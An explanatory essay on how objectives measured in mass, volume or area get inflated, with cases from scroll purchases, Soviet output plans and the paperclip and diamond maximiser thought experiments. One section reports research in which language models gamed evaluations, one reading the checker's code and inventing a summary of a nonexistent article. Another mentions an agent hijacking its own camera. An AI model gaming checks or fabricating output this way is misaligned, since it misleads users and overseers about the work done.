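# Objectives measured in mass, volume or area, and how filler, dilution and cheap bulk inflate them

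## Why amounts are used instead of counts, and how an amount can be inflated

Contracts, production plans, taxes and scoring rules for software often tie a reward to output, which requires measuring output. Some measures count items, such as nails, fossils, cigarettes or answers. Others give an amount, such as tonnes of steel, litres of milk, hectares of forest or words of text. Anyone whose pay or score depends on the measure has a reason to raise it in the easiest way, which differs between counts and amounts. Cutting one item in two raises a count but not an amount, which is a good reason to prefer amounts. However, people can still raise an amount by adding material that is worth little or nothing.

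### Extensive and intensive measures

If you pour two one-litre bottles of water, both at 20 °C, into an empty bucket, you get two litres of water, still at 20 °C. Volume is an extensive measure, meaning a quantity that adds up over parts, as are mass, the area of a field and the length of a text. Temperature is an intensive measure, which does not add up this way. Other intensive measures include density, concentration and average quality.

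The German mathematician Georg Helm introduced the terms "extensive" and "intensive" into physics in 1898, and the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which standardises chemical vocabulary, still defines both. Its entry *extensive quantity* (2025) defines the term as a physical quantity "whose magnitude is additive for subsystems". Its entry *intensive quantity* (2014) defines that term as a quantity whose magnitude does not depend on the extent of the system.

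Measuring by mass removes the reward for cutting material into more pieces, because mass is additive. If a block A with mass M(A) is cut into n pieces, A₁ to Aₙ, then M(A₁) + M(A₂) + … + M(Aₙ) = M(A) for any n. Cutting a 10 kg block into ten 1 kg blocks raises the count from one to ten but leaves the total mass unchanged. A measure with this property is called partition-invariant, meaning that it does not depend on how many pieces or lots the same material comes in.

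Some physical quantities that look like amounts lack the property. Total surface area is one. A cube with one-metre sides has 6 square metres of surface, and the eight half-metre cubes that a saw makes of it have 12 between them. (The area of a field or a sheet of leather is a different matter, and does add up.)

The payment also has to be proportional to the amount. Suppose a buyer pays the square root of each block's volume in litres. A 100-litre block earns 10, but four 25-litre blocks earn 5 each, or 20 in total, so the seller gains by cutting blocks up. If the buyer pays the square of the volume instead, the whole block earns 10,000 and the four quarters earn 2,500 in total, so the seller gains by gluing blocks together. Only a flat rate per litre removes both incentives. A price per item is an extreme case of the square-root problem, since it pays as much for a splinter as for the whole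 block.

### Fossils, scrolls and cigarettes

According to a much-repeated story, Ralph von Koenigswald, a German-Dutch palaeontologist who collected early human fossils at Sangiran, Java, in the late 1930s, offered local helpers a payment for each piece they brought him, and they broke specimens into splinters to bring him more pieces. Christine Hertler's encyclopedia entry *Von Koenigswald, Gustav Heinrich Ralph* supports at least part of this. It records that a skull from the site initially consisted of thirty fragments and that the collectors damaged it while collecting it. It does not mention payment by the piece, so the motive is less well supported than the damage.

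The buyers of the Dead Sea Scrolls paid by area. Frank Moore Cross, an American scholar on the team that edited the fragments from Cave 4 at Qumran, described the purchases in *Reminiscences of the Early Days* (2000). The agreed price was one Jordanian dinar, about $2.80, per square centimetre. In the summer of 1956, after receiving a gift of about $6,000, Jordan's Director of Antiquities sent word to the dealer, known as Kando, that his office would buy 2,100 square centimetres of inscribed material. A 40 cm² fragment would sell for 40 dinars whole or in quarters, so the seller gained nothing by tearing it. Cross does not say the buyers chose area for this reason, and they may just have found it convenient.

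Two further details in his account show that a flat rate by area ignores differences in value between pieces. The buyers added "a bit of bakhsheesh for large pieces", which were worth more to the editors because they could place most of them in known manuscripts within the day. A flat rate only removes the reward for tearing, but with the bonus, tearing up a large piece lost the seller a little money. A flat rate also gives sellers a reason to part with their poorest pieces first. Kando, as Cross saw it, kept the best fragments for last in the expectation of a higher price, which he got. By 1960, when Cross negotiated for a far better preserved scroll of Psalms from another cave, the old rate per square centimetre was useless even as an opening offer, and the buyers paid $60,000.

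The incentive can also be to lower a count. Where a government charges duty per cigarette, the maker could pay less by selling one very long roll for the smoker to cut up at home. *Council Directive 2011/64/EU* (2011), the European Union's codified rules on tobacco duty, prevents this by tying the count to length. A roll of more than 8 cm and up to 11 cm, excluding the filter, counts as two cigarettes, and longer rolls count as more. This count is only roughly partition-invariant because it rises in steps, but merging two cigarettes into one no longer halves the duty.

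### Raising the total without cutting anything

An amount stays the same however the material is divided, but it still measures something other than what the buyer wants. The usual definition of this general problem in AI research comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which describes it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In the paper's example, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the program controlling the arm learned to collect the reward by turning the red block upside down without stacking it.

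The more recent *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines an action as specification gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function. Both conditions matter for amounts. If a shipowner orders ballast by the tonne and receives the cheapest heavy rubble, the supplier has not gamed the order, because the shipowner wanted only weight. Putting the same rubble in a delivery of ore is gaming, because it adds to the measured weight but the buyer wanted ore.

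Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested language models in eight settings where an unintended action would score well. Every frontier model in the study, most of them from 2025, took such actions at least some of the time in a majority of the settings. In one setting, the model had to answer a set of tasks, but one of the task files was empty. To pass the check, the model only had to give an answer to every task in the right basic format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the code for that check and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. In each of four pairs of open-weight models, the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its specification 32% to 170% more often than the version before that training. This fits Krakovna and colleagues' warning six years earlier that a very good algorithm can find a degenerate solution that a poorer one would miss.

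The word optimiser will stand here for any person, firm or algorithm that searches for the highest score on an objective. When the objective is an amount, an optimiser can inflate it in three ways without splitting anything:

- Padding adds filler, meaning material that raises the measured total and adds little or no value: a merchant puts stones at the bottom of a sack of potatoes.
- Dilution mixes filler into a valued substance so that the whole mixture counts as that substance: a supplier thins paint and sells it by the litre.
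- Choosing cheap bulk means making whatever kind of output earns the most measured quantity per unit of cost, in preference to output that is worth more: a quarry with a tonnage target ships gravel and leaves its marble in the ground.

Filler, dilution and cheap bulk overlap (stones ground to dust and stirred into flour are dilution), but they call for different remedies. A buyer who tips out the sack will see the stones. Thinned paint looks like paint, so the buyer needs a test to find the thinner. The gravel is good, and the quarry has cheated nobody. An inspector could examine every truckload without learning that the quarry left the marble behind. The fault lies in a target that treats a tonne of gravel as equal to a tonne of marble.

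### The arithmetic of the cheapest material

Suppose an optimiser has a budget B and can buy materials that cost c₁, c₂, … per kilogram. If it spends s₁ on the first, s₂ on the second and so on, with the amounts summing to B, the total mass is

s₁/c₁ + s₂/c₂ + …

A unit of money buys 1/c kilograms of a material that costs c per kilogram, so it buys the most of the cheapest material. The total therefore cannot exceed the budget B divided by the lowest cost per kilogram, and it reaches that limit only if the whole budget is spent on the cheapest material (or on several tied for cheapest).

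A budget of 1,000 can buy 100 kg of a valued material at 10 per kilogram, 1,000 kg of filler at 1 per kilogram, or a mixture of the two. Moving one unit of money from the valued material to filler removes 0.1 kg of the material and adds 1 kg of filler. This net gain of 0.9 kg is the same for the last unit as for the first, so an optimiser that maximises mass spends the whole budget on filler.

This calculation does not include what the materials are worth, so the purchase that maximises mass is the same whether the valued material sells for 20 per kilogram or 20,000. Only costs and limits on supply can change that purchase. If only 400 kg of filler is available, the optimiser buys all of it for 400 and spends the remaining 600 on 60 kg of the valued material, for a total of 460 kg. A fine for adding filler effectively adds to its cost. To make filler no cheaper than the valued material, the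 expected fine must be 9 per kilogram, so if inspectors catch one kilogram in twenty, the fine itself must be 180 per kilogram caught.

The same figures show why an amount can be a better objective than a count, even though filler inflates it. Someone with a hammer could break 100 kg of the valued material into 100,000 one-gram chips at almost no cost, and could raise the count further by making the chips smaller. Filler has to be bought, so in the example it can raise the total at most tenfold, which is the ratio of the two prices. This limit offers some protection when filler costs a tenth as much as the valued material, but very little when the filler is as cheap as water.

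### Grade and assay

Grade is the share of a mixture that is the valued substance, from 0 to 1. The miners' word is handy for any mixture, and here it means a share by mass. Four ways of spending the budget of 1,000 give the following:

| Spent on valued material | Spent on filler | Total mass (kg) | Valued material (kg) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 500 | 500 | 550 | 50 | 0.09 |
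| 100 | 900 | 910 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Total mass rises down the table while the quantity the buyer cares about falls to zero. Grade is an intensive measure, so when batches are combined, their masses add but their grades average, weighted by mass. Combining 100 kg at a grade of 0.9 with 300 kg at 0.5 gives 400 kg at 0.6. Multiplying mass by grade gives the mass of valued material, which is why a quality score can, under the right conditions, remove the reward for adding filler.

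Buyers can't observe grade directly, however, so they pay on an estimate from an assay, a test of grade or quality. The estimate can be wrong because of where the sample comes from. A scoop from the top of a sack of potatoes can miss the stones underneath, giving an assayed grade of 1. The estimate can also be wrong because the test measures a property that usually goes along with the valued substance. For example, a gold bar can be tested by calculating its density from its mass and volume, but tungsten is almost exactly as dense as gold, so a bar with a tungsten core passes. An honest supplier's assays may err in either direction, and the errors may well average out over many lots, but an optimiser looks for errors in its favour. If it finds a filler that the assay scores at 1, multiplying mass by assayed grade again rewards total mass, and the earlier calculation about the cheapest material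 still applies.

An amount is a sum over parts that ignores their arrangement, so a watch weighs the same after a hammer smashes it. Grade also ignores arrangement, because it describes composition, which crushing and stirring don't change. Neither measure captures how parts fit together, which matters for a working machine, an argument or a forest.

The nine cases examined here include thought experiments about machines, a state's output plans, the trade in farm goods and the training of software. The account of each case covers what happened (or, in a thought experiment, would happen) when the objective rewarded quantity alone, what correction somebody tried, and what the optimiser did next.

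## Paperclips by mass and diamond by the atom: two thought experiments

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial agent that does whatever it expects will lead to the most paperclips. Writers on AI risk use it to argue that a very capable machine could pursue a goal people would find worthless, and do great harm in the process. In the usual definition, from AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer*, the agent's utility function (the formula that scores each possible outcome) is proportional to "the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each paperclip lasts".

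This formula treats time as an amount. One clip that lasts 10,000 years scores the same as 10,000 clips that last a year each, and melting a clip down to bend it again earns nothing. An agent that maximised the number of clips ever made could instead keep raising its score by melting and remaking the same gram of steel forever. But the formula still treats the clips themselves as items to count.

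In August 2011 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, asked whether paperclip maximisers care about the mass of paperclips, the number, or both. The metal for N clips will also make N + 1 slightly smaller ones. A maximiser that cares only about number should make the smaller clips, while one that cares only about mass has no reason to prefer either size, as long as the clips still hold paper.

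One respondent objected that the agent's goal was too poorly defined for the question to have an answer. Nobody has built a paperclip maximiser to examine, but people can work out what would follow from each way of writing the objective, so a thought experiment can expose a gap in the definition. It can't show how often engineers would write such an objective, or whether a machine trained on it would end up pursuing it.

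### The smallest clip that qualifies

An agent that maximises the number of clips makes each one as small as the definition of a paperclip allows, since counts reward splitting. Clippy, in *User:Clippy*, a LessWrong profile whose owner plays the part of a paperclip maximiser, gives a definition with a lower limit. A paperclip is a piece of wire with three inward bends that can hold several ordinary sheets together along one side without damaging them. Anything too small or weak to do this scores nothing, so a given mass can't become infinitely many paperclips. (In a forum reply, the same contributor put the required number of sheets at fewer than ten, but had not settled on an exact figure.)

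Suppose an ordinary clip weighs 1 gram and the lightest clip that passes the test weighs 0.1 gram. A tonne of wire makes a million ordinary clips or ten million of the lightest, so the agent can raise the count at most tenfold by shrinking the clips.

The time each clip lasts may stop the shrinking sooner, because thin wire rusts through faster. If a clip of mass m lasts T(m) years and nobody remakes the broken ones, a stock of metal M yields

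(M/m) × T(m)

clip-years. Say that a 1-gram clip lasts 1,000 years, a half-gram clip 600 and a quarter-gram clip 200. A tonne of metal then gives 1 billion, 1.2 billion and 0.8 billion clip-years respectively, and the agent makes half-gram clips. Shrinking a clip pays only while its life falls by a smaller proportion than its mass.

### What a mass of paperclips leaves open

Rewarding mass removes the incentive to shrink the clips, but the score then no longer depends on how much paper they can hold.

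This makes heavier wire attractive to anyone who supplies clips by the tonne, although nobody mentions it in the forum posts. An office that wants a million 1-gram clips might order a tonne and receive 100,000 clips of 10 grams each. All of them pass Clippy's test. If a 1-gram clip would have held the same papers, the other 9 grams in each clip are filler. The filler counts because the test applies to the whole clip, and a clip that passes is weighed with everything in it. A supplier could even make the wire with a slag core.

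The posts also leave out the possibility of using a dense, cheap metal. If money limits production, the agent buys whichever usable metal costs least per kilogram, as in the earlier arithmetic, regardless of density. Density helps when something else is scarce. Lead is about 44% denser than steel, so if a factory's machines can bend only a fixed number of clips of a fixed size, switching to lead raises the tonnage by about 44%. Lead alone may be too soft to grip paper, but a lead core inside a steel sheath might qualify as a paperclip.

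One forum contributor asked Clippy whether a single paperclip the size of a planet would be better or worse than the same mass of millimetre-sized ones. The two options score the same by mass, but the small clips score far higher by count, since the Earth's mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kg would make 6 × 10²⁷ one-gram clips. The giant clip would presumably fail Clippy's test anyway, because it could hardly fasten a few office sheets at the edge. In a half-joking post from 2023, another contributor pointed out that gravity would deform a clip that large and guessed, without doing the calculation, that the limit was around the size of Australia.

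A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Help me transition to human society* suggested that Clippy's goal might be an intensive measure, the average density of paperclips in the universe. If the agent can't change the volume of the universe, this ranks outcomes the same way as the total does. Averaging over the agent's own warehouse instead would give a box just big enough for one clip the same score as a packed warehouse the size of a city. The commenter also noted that any of these quantities may lack a definite value in an infinite universe. If there are already infinitely many paperclips, making another one doesn't change the total.

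### Diamond, one atom at a time

The diamond maximiser is an imagined agent that makes as much diamond as it can. Yudkowsky described it in 2015 in *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on Arbital, a reference website that covered AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He chose diamond because physics seems to define it exactly. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any atom with six protons in its nucleus. The agent's score is the total time that all such atoms spend bonded in this way.

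The diamond score is formally a count of atoms, but nobody can raise it by splitting things, because half a carbon atom isn't a carbon atom. A one-carat stone (0.2 grams) contains about 10²² atoms, and the score of a larger stone rises almost exactly with its mass. Cutting a stone in two slightly lowers the score, since atoms on the new faces lose some of their neighbours. The loss is tiny for anything big enough to see, as fewer than one atom in a million lies at the surface of a one-centimetre cube. Still, it favours keeping stones whole, much as the scroll buyers' bonus favoured large pieces.

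Filler adds nothing to the score under this definition. In graphite, the form of carbon in pencils, each atom bonds to only three others. Mixing 900 grams of graphite into 100 grams of diamond dust makes 1 kilogram of powder, but the score is still that of 100 grams of diamond. Silicon is a closer imitation because its atoms form the same four-neighbour pattern, as the American Mathematical Society notes on its *Visual Insight* blog, but it doesn't count because a silicon atom has fourteen protons.

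The paperclip test applies to a whole object, and if the object passes, all its mass counts, including any slag. Because the diamond test applies to each atom, an atom of filler doesn't count even when it is in the same lump as diamond. The total is what a buyer would get by multiplying quantity by grade with a perfect assay. No similar test exists for paperclips, because an iron atom has the same kind of neighbours in a paperclip as in a nail. A wire is a paperclip because of the position of its bends, which are a centimetre or so apart.

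Testing each atom deals with padding and dilution, but leaves room for cheap bulk. Industrial grit scores as well per atom as a flawless gem, so a jeweller who used this objective would get grit. Another possible substitute is BC8, a high-pressure structure that carbon may take inside carbon-rich planets. Theory suggests that it would also be stable in ordinary conditions (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2024). Its atoms also have four carbon neighbours, so all except those at the surface would count as diamond. Arbital allows for such surprises by accepting any crisp definition that has no "unforeseen maximum" at things people don't see as diamonds. BC8 scores the same as diamond per atom, so the agent would prefer it only if it took fewer resources to make.

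### Finding the same atoms after the physics changes

Nobody knows how to write a program that would reliably maximise diamond, even with unlimited computing power, and Arbital presents this as an open problem. Part of the trouble is that the agent can only apply the definition of diamond to its own model of the world, and it may replace that model as it learns.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of things that a model uses to describe the world, such as atoms and the bonds between them. If an agent's goal refers to those things and the agent then adopts a model without them, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. In a quantum model, as de Blanc pointed out, atoms are neither clearly defined nor fundamental, and the model may not refer to them at all.

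*Ontology identification* works through a deliberately unrealistic example in which the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the agent's model, each atom is an entry with a type number and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6. To write the definition of diamond as code, the programmers tell the agent to count the type-6 entries whose list contains exactly four other type-6 entries.

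Now the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. If it can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, its simplest explanation is that a gigantic computer, built from such atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent sees through its camera. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer. Real diamonds are made of protons, neutrons and electrons and contain no type-6 entries, so the test gives them no credit, just as it gave graphite none.

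One way around the problem is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, since its sensory data keeps the same format when its model of physics changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the builders care about changes in the world. An agent rewarded for seeing diamonds could take over its own camera and show itself pictures of them, earning the reward without making any diamonds.

Another way is to describe diamond by its structure and have the agent look in each new model for anything that matches. "Things bonded to four similar things" would still apply when one physical theory replaced another, but it describes silicon as well as carbon. *Ontology identification* also considers a more detailed description that includes the smaller parts of a carbon atom, six of each kind. That would exclude silicon, but the programmers would have to know about those parts first.

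The discovery of neutrons shows why a new theory may force a decision about value. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same kinds of bond, so someone who values diamond has to decide whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Under Arbital's definition it does, because the definition allows any number of neutrons, but somebody who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have written that clause. An agent could also run into the problem well before it discovered any new physics, by finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds in its model.

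*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes how fairly simple training methods might produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds. The proposal doesn't require the AI to maximise diamond, so it doesn't need a formula for the exact amount. The paper doesn't report training such an AI.

### Whether the definition affects the danger

Many people who use these examples would say that the choice between number, mass and atoms hardly matters. An agent with twice the metal can make twice as many minimum-sized clips or twice the mass of clips, and one with twice the carbon can make twice the diamond. A powerful agent with any of these goals would therefore have a reason to gather material and energy without limit. In his retelling in *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun says that such an agent needn't hate anybody to take the resources that people need. The diamond agent would start with carbon rather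 than iron, and human bodies, which are about 18% carbon, would be a possible source.

The original lesson didn't depend on the wording of the goal either. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, Yudkowsky has since said he meant a machine whose makers gave it some other goal but that came to pursue something arbitrary because of how its internal processes developed, not a machine that somebody had told to make paperclips. A comment on Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* likewise uses the name for any AI whose goal doesn't match human preferences, with results as worthless to people as a universe of paperclips.

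This reply seems right about an agent powerful enough to take whatever it wants, if such an agent would behave like a maximiser. The evidence that it would is theoretical. Earlier arguments held that advanced AI systems would seek resources by default. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe these arguments as intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to put them in mathematical form. The reply also has little bearing on an optimiser that has to work with what it is given. A factory manager with a fixed allotment of steel can't seize more, but he can decide whether to make small clips or heavy ones.

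## Soviet output plans in tonnes, square metres and hectares

Soviet factory managers faced much the same choice as the manager with a fixed allotment of steel. From the late 1920s the state owned almost all industry and gave each enterprise (a factory, mine or similar unit) a plan that set its output and allotted its materials. Planners often expressed the output in tonnes, metres or square metres, and managers earned bonuses for reaching the figure. The measure by which superiors judge an enterprise is called a success indicator. In *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*, the British economist Alec Nove (1958) treated the choice of indicator as a problem in its own right.

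### How a target reached the factory

In *Soviet Planning Archives*, Markevich and Gregory (2003) reconstructed the planning process of the 1930s from government and ministry files that had been secret until the early 1990s. The Politburo, the small group of party leaders around Stalin, discussed only very broad figures, such as the gross output of heavy industry or the volume of freight. Apart from grain collections, it didn't normally set targets for particular products. Gosplan, the State Planning Commission, worked out figures for the ministries. Each ministry divided its share among its main administrations, which ran branches such as metals or wool, and these set targets for the enterprises. Requests and information went back up, with bargaining at every level. The ministries fought to keep their plans as general as possible, leaving out detail on individual enterprises.

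In the mid-1930s Gosplan had only about 700 specialists, and the planning departments of the ministries for heavy and light industry had between 50 and 100 employees each. *An Economic History of Russia*, a post on the blog Merchants and Mechanics that draws on later books by Nove and by Peter Rutland, puts the number of goods at about 12 million, counting every type of ball bearing and every size of brown shoe separately. An annual plan matched supply with use for fewer than 30,000 items. To cover everything, each item would have had to stand for at least 400 goods on average, and in practice the planners left millions of goods out.

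A plan line that covers 400 goods needs a unit they all share. Any steel product has a weight and any sheet of glass has an area, so tonnes and square metres were convenient units. But a target for the whole line leaves the manager to decide which of the goods to make. If the line is men's footwear, the factory can meet its target with casual shoes while workers go without boots.

Small differences in total output mattered because of the bonus. In a report to the party's Central Committee on 19 November 1962, printed in the Tomsk newspaper Красное знамя (1962), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that a plant just short of its tonnage target lost its bonus, while a plant that met its target by making heavier, easier goods received one. A mill on course to roll 98 tonnes of sheet against a target of 100 could close the gap by making every sheet about 2% thicker.

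### Glass by the tonne, then by the square metre

The best-documented case is glass. *The Product Mix* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) takes its history from Gregory Grossman's 1960 study of Soviet output statistics. In the early 1930s, planners adopted the tonne as the unit for the whole glass industry, from window panes to tumblers. This was sensible because the raw materials and the molten glass were already measured by weight, and a single unit made it easier to calculate how much raw material a factory needed to produce a given amount of molten glass.

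Factories responded to the weight target by making the thickest and heaviest glass they could, which worsened an acute shortage. Grossman says the panes were also thick because the factories were having trouble with a new process for making glass in a continuous sheet.

On 2 April 1934 the government changed the units to square metres for window glass and pieces for glassware. Window glass then apparently became steadily thinner. By the mid-1950s it averaged about 2 millimetres, compared with about 2.7 millimetres in the United States. Grossman also found that 30% to 35% of the flat glass delivered to Soviet building sites seemed to arrive broken, which Nutter and colleagues attribute to careless handling as well as thinness.

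A cubic metre of glass weighs about 2.5 tonnes, so a tonne makes 200 square metres of glass 2 millimetres thick, or 148 square metres at 2.7 millimetres. If a third of the thin glass breaks on the way, only 133 square metres arrive whole. The thicker glass would deliver more usable glass per tonne if less than about a tenth of it broke. The factory had no reason to make this calculation, because panes counted towards its target before they left on the lorry.

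Because a target in tonnes doesn't measure area and a target in square metres doesn't measure thickness, a factory can meet the first with glass too thick to cover many windows, or the second with glass too thin to survive. In later retellings, including the Merchants and Mechanics account, the thin panes shatter in the first storm, but Grossman's figures are for breakage in delivery.

### Heavy metal and light substitutes

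The rolled-steel figures for 1954 show factories choosing cheap bulk on a large scale. Premier Nikolai Bulganin gave them in a July 1955 speech quoted by Nutter and colleagues. The Ministry of Ferrous Metallurgy exceeded its total plan for rolled metal by 173,000 tonnes but fell short by 155,000 tonnes on special steel sections, 85,000 on rolled wire and 25,000 on rolled wheels. To make up for those shortfalls of 265,000 tonnes and still exceed the total, it must have produced 438,000 tonnes more of other rolled metal than planned. Bulganin said that the special sections were in short supply, so customers were getting extra steel of other kinds while they waited for what they needed.

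Khrushchev explained in his 1962 report why a steelworks would do this. Heavy billets take far less labour per tonne than small sections, cold-rolled sheet or pipe, but a tonne of each counted equally towards the plan. He made the same complaint about cement, which plants measured in tonnes even though stronger grades cost more to make, and about reinforced concrete, which they measured in cubic metres.

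Measuring output in tonnes also makes a switch to a lighter product look like a decline. Khrushchev cited an estimate that polyethylene could replace 67,000 tonnes of lead in cables, at a rate of one tonne of plastic for every three tonnes of lead. Measured by weight, output would have fallen by nearly 45,000 tonnes. He accused the planners of wearing "steel blinkers" and of failing to notice materials that were better and cheaper than metal, though he wasn't discussing factory bonuses at that point.

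*Planning Problems in the USSR*, a book by Michael Ellman cited on the forum Skeptics Stack Exchange, describes a chemical equipment factory in Tambov that avoided switching to better models because they were lighter and its output was measured by weight.

Whether weight targets made Soviet chandeliers heavy is harder to judge. Another contributor to the forum recalls light fittings so heavy that they tore out of the ceiling, and blames targets set by weight. Western economists often quote a 1959 speech in which Khrushchev gave the same explanation. In 1962, though, he blamed the heavy chandeliers and brass railings of stations and ships on vulgar taste. Both causes could have operated, and examining a surviving chandelier wouldn't show which did.

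### The giant nail

In a famous story about Soviet planning, a nail factory with a target for the number of nails makes huge quantities of tiny ones. When the planners change the target to weight, the factory makes a few enormous nails.

Contributors to Skeptics Stack Exchange traced the giant nail to a cartoon on page 5 of issue 5, 1954, of *Krokodil*, a Soviet satirical magazine. It shows a single nail so big that cranes have to hold it up. In one contributor's translation of the caption, a worker asks who needs such a nail, and an official replies that this doesn't matter because they have fulfilled the plan at once. Some retellings add that the manager received the Order of Lenin.

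Three years later, *Newsweek* reported the story as fact and placed the factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga. In its version, the manager made only small nails under the first target and only large ones under the second. The article, as quoted on the forum, does not name the factory or the manager, and it gives no date or output figures. Nobody in the discussion produced a factory record, a plan or a ministry report to support the story.

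The magazine's cartoon may have exaggerated a real factory, as one contributor suggested, or the joke may have later been reported as news. A nail factory with a target in tonnes would have had the same reason to prefer large nails as a steelworks had to prefer heavy billets. A published account of shortfalls by product supports the steelworks example, but the only evidence for the nail factory is the cartoon and a later anecdote.

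### Hectares ploughed and metres drilled

Until 1958, state Machine and Tractor Stations did most of the ploughing for Soviet collective farms and measured their work in hectares, which don't account for depth. According to many accounts of Soviet farming, drivers paid by the hectare ploughed too shallowly. Ploughing a hectare to a depth of 20 centimetres moves 2,000 cubic metres of soil, and ploughing it to 10 centimetres moves half as much. If engine power limits how much soil a driver can move in a day, halving the depth roughly doubles the area ploughed.

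In the drilling story, geological crews have a target in metres. The first hundred metres of a borehole are quick to drill, but deeper down the rock is often harder, and the crew has to haul up a longer string of pipe whenever it changes the bit. Ten holes of 100 metres earn the same credit as one of 1,000 metres and take much less time. A crew that drills only shallow holes can meet its target every year without reaching a deposit that lies at 600 metres.

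Total length drilled is partition-invariant, meaning it stays the same however the metres are divided among holes. That was an advantage when the buyer was paying for scrolls, but it doesn't help here, because the geologists wanted depth and each metre costs less to drill in several shallow holes than in one deep one.

Both stories are common in Western writing on the Soviet economy, but the usual tellings don't include measurements of furrows or boreholes to compare with Grossman's figures for glass. They are better evidence of what the payment rewarded than of how often people exploited it. "Merchants and Mechanics" repeats a related story about lorries with targets in tonne-kilometres (weight carried multiplied by distance), in which drivers took roundabout routes or moved goods that didn't need moving.

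Soviet statistics measured woollen cloth in metres of length, so a narrow bolt counted the same as a wide one of the same length. Nutter and colleagues report that the average width of the cloth fell between 1940 and 1955. They don't attribute the fall to the unit, and a shortage of wool could also have caused it.

### How much weight the complaints can bear

Much of the evidence comes from complaints in Soviet speeches and newspapers, which Nove warned against relying on too heavily. In a 1956 article that Nutter and colleagues quote, he pointed out that the authorities used publicity selectively. A burst of criticism might mean that an industry had got worse, that officials had started a campaign to improve it, or that they wanted to discredit its minister. He added that Western firms would also have looked worse if newspapers could publish their private affairs. He attributed much of the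 poor workmanship to industry's rapid growth with half-trained workers from the countryside, and to the low priority of consumer goods.

Nutter and colleagues accepted most of this but thought the warning too strong. In their reading, complaints about many different products came at the same time, when industry was struggling to meet its targets, which a campaign against one industry wouldn't explain. They also found an opposite case in cement. Between 1928 and 1937, output of the better grades grew faster than output of the poorer ones, so output weighted by price rose 25% more than tonnage. A target in tonnes gave plants no credit for the better grades, so some other pressure or instruction evidently led to more of them.

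Customers could also refuse goods. In the first nine months of 1956, the Ministry of Agriculture's receiving agents rejected more than 15% of farm machinery. Inspectors turned down 28% of the DT-54 tractors from the Stalingrad plant in the same period. One group of machine builders said it had returned about 100 tonnes of useless castings to its suppliers that year. The armed forces stationed their own inspectors in factories, and Soviet tanks and artillery had a good reputation abroad.

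Civilian buyers were usually in a weaker position. Because most goods were scarce, a factory that refused a delivery might get no replacement. The official standards could also be very lax. In 1936, inspectors could class a bolt of woollen cloth as defective only if it had more than 120 holes and 240 spots or stains. A decree of 10 July 1940 made substandard output punishable by five to eight years in prison for those responsible. But a thick pane or an unwanted steel billet may meet every standard, so punishing defects does little to stop a factory from making the wrong mix of products.

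The plans kept changing. Rutland estimated that a typical enterprise's plan might go through six to ten major revisions in a year. Eugene Zaleski, who compared Soviet plans with their results, concluded that in practice officials allocated resources case by case after adopting a plan, and that the economy was managed more than planned. This makes it harder to blame a particular shortage on the unit in the original plan, because the target, the supplies or both may have changed since then.

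Managers also had a reason to stop once they had met the target. Planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a factory that far exceeded its plan could expect a much harder one. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, a manager would usually inflate the total only as far as he needed to.

### Adjusting the tonne

Some industries kept a physical unit and corrected it for composition. Before the revolution, Russian soap contained about 85% fatty acids, the useful ingredient. Factories then replaced more and more of these with cheaper fillers, and the share fell to about 40% in 1930. Soviet statisticians therefore converted output into soap with a standard 40% content, so 100 kilograms of fatty acids counted as 250 kilograms of soap however much filler the factory added.

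The official unit for fertiliser was superphosphate with a given phosphoric acid content, but the total also included ground natural phosphate, a crushed rock that is much cheaper to make and dissolves less well. Its share of the tonnage rose from about 10% in 1928 to 45% in 1932, then fell to 19% by 1955. Adjusting for acid content would correct for any lower acid content in the rock, but not for its lower solubility.

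Soviet writers sometimes cited the increasing weight of cotton cloth per square metre as an improvement in quality. Nutter and colleagues found that the cloth was heavier because mills were using much coarser yarn, which more than offset the weight lost by weaving fewer threads per centimetre. Anyone who judged the cloth by weight would therefore have rated the cheaper product higher.

### Gross output in roubles

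A factory that makes lathes, presses and spare parts can't usefully add up their weights or numbers, but it can add up their prices. Before 1965 the main value target was gross output, the total value in roubles of what an enterprise produced, including materials bought from others and the cost of unfinished goods.

Gross output included the price of materials, so a factory could raise it by using expensive ones. Suppose a factory has enough workers to make 1,000 coats, and the work on each adds 20 roubles. With cloth at 30 roubles a coat, gross output is 50,000 roubles. With cloth at 80 roubles it is 100,000, although the tailors have done the same work. The customer pays for the cloth and the factory gets credit for its price, so the manager wants the most expensive cloth he can get, unlike the optimiser in the earlier arithmetic, which had a fixed budget and bought the cheapest material.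 Making cheap coats lowers his gross output, however many people want them. Khrushchev told the Central Committee in 1962 that the gross output target made cheap goods and the most complex ones unprofitable for enterprises to make.

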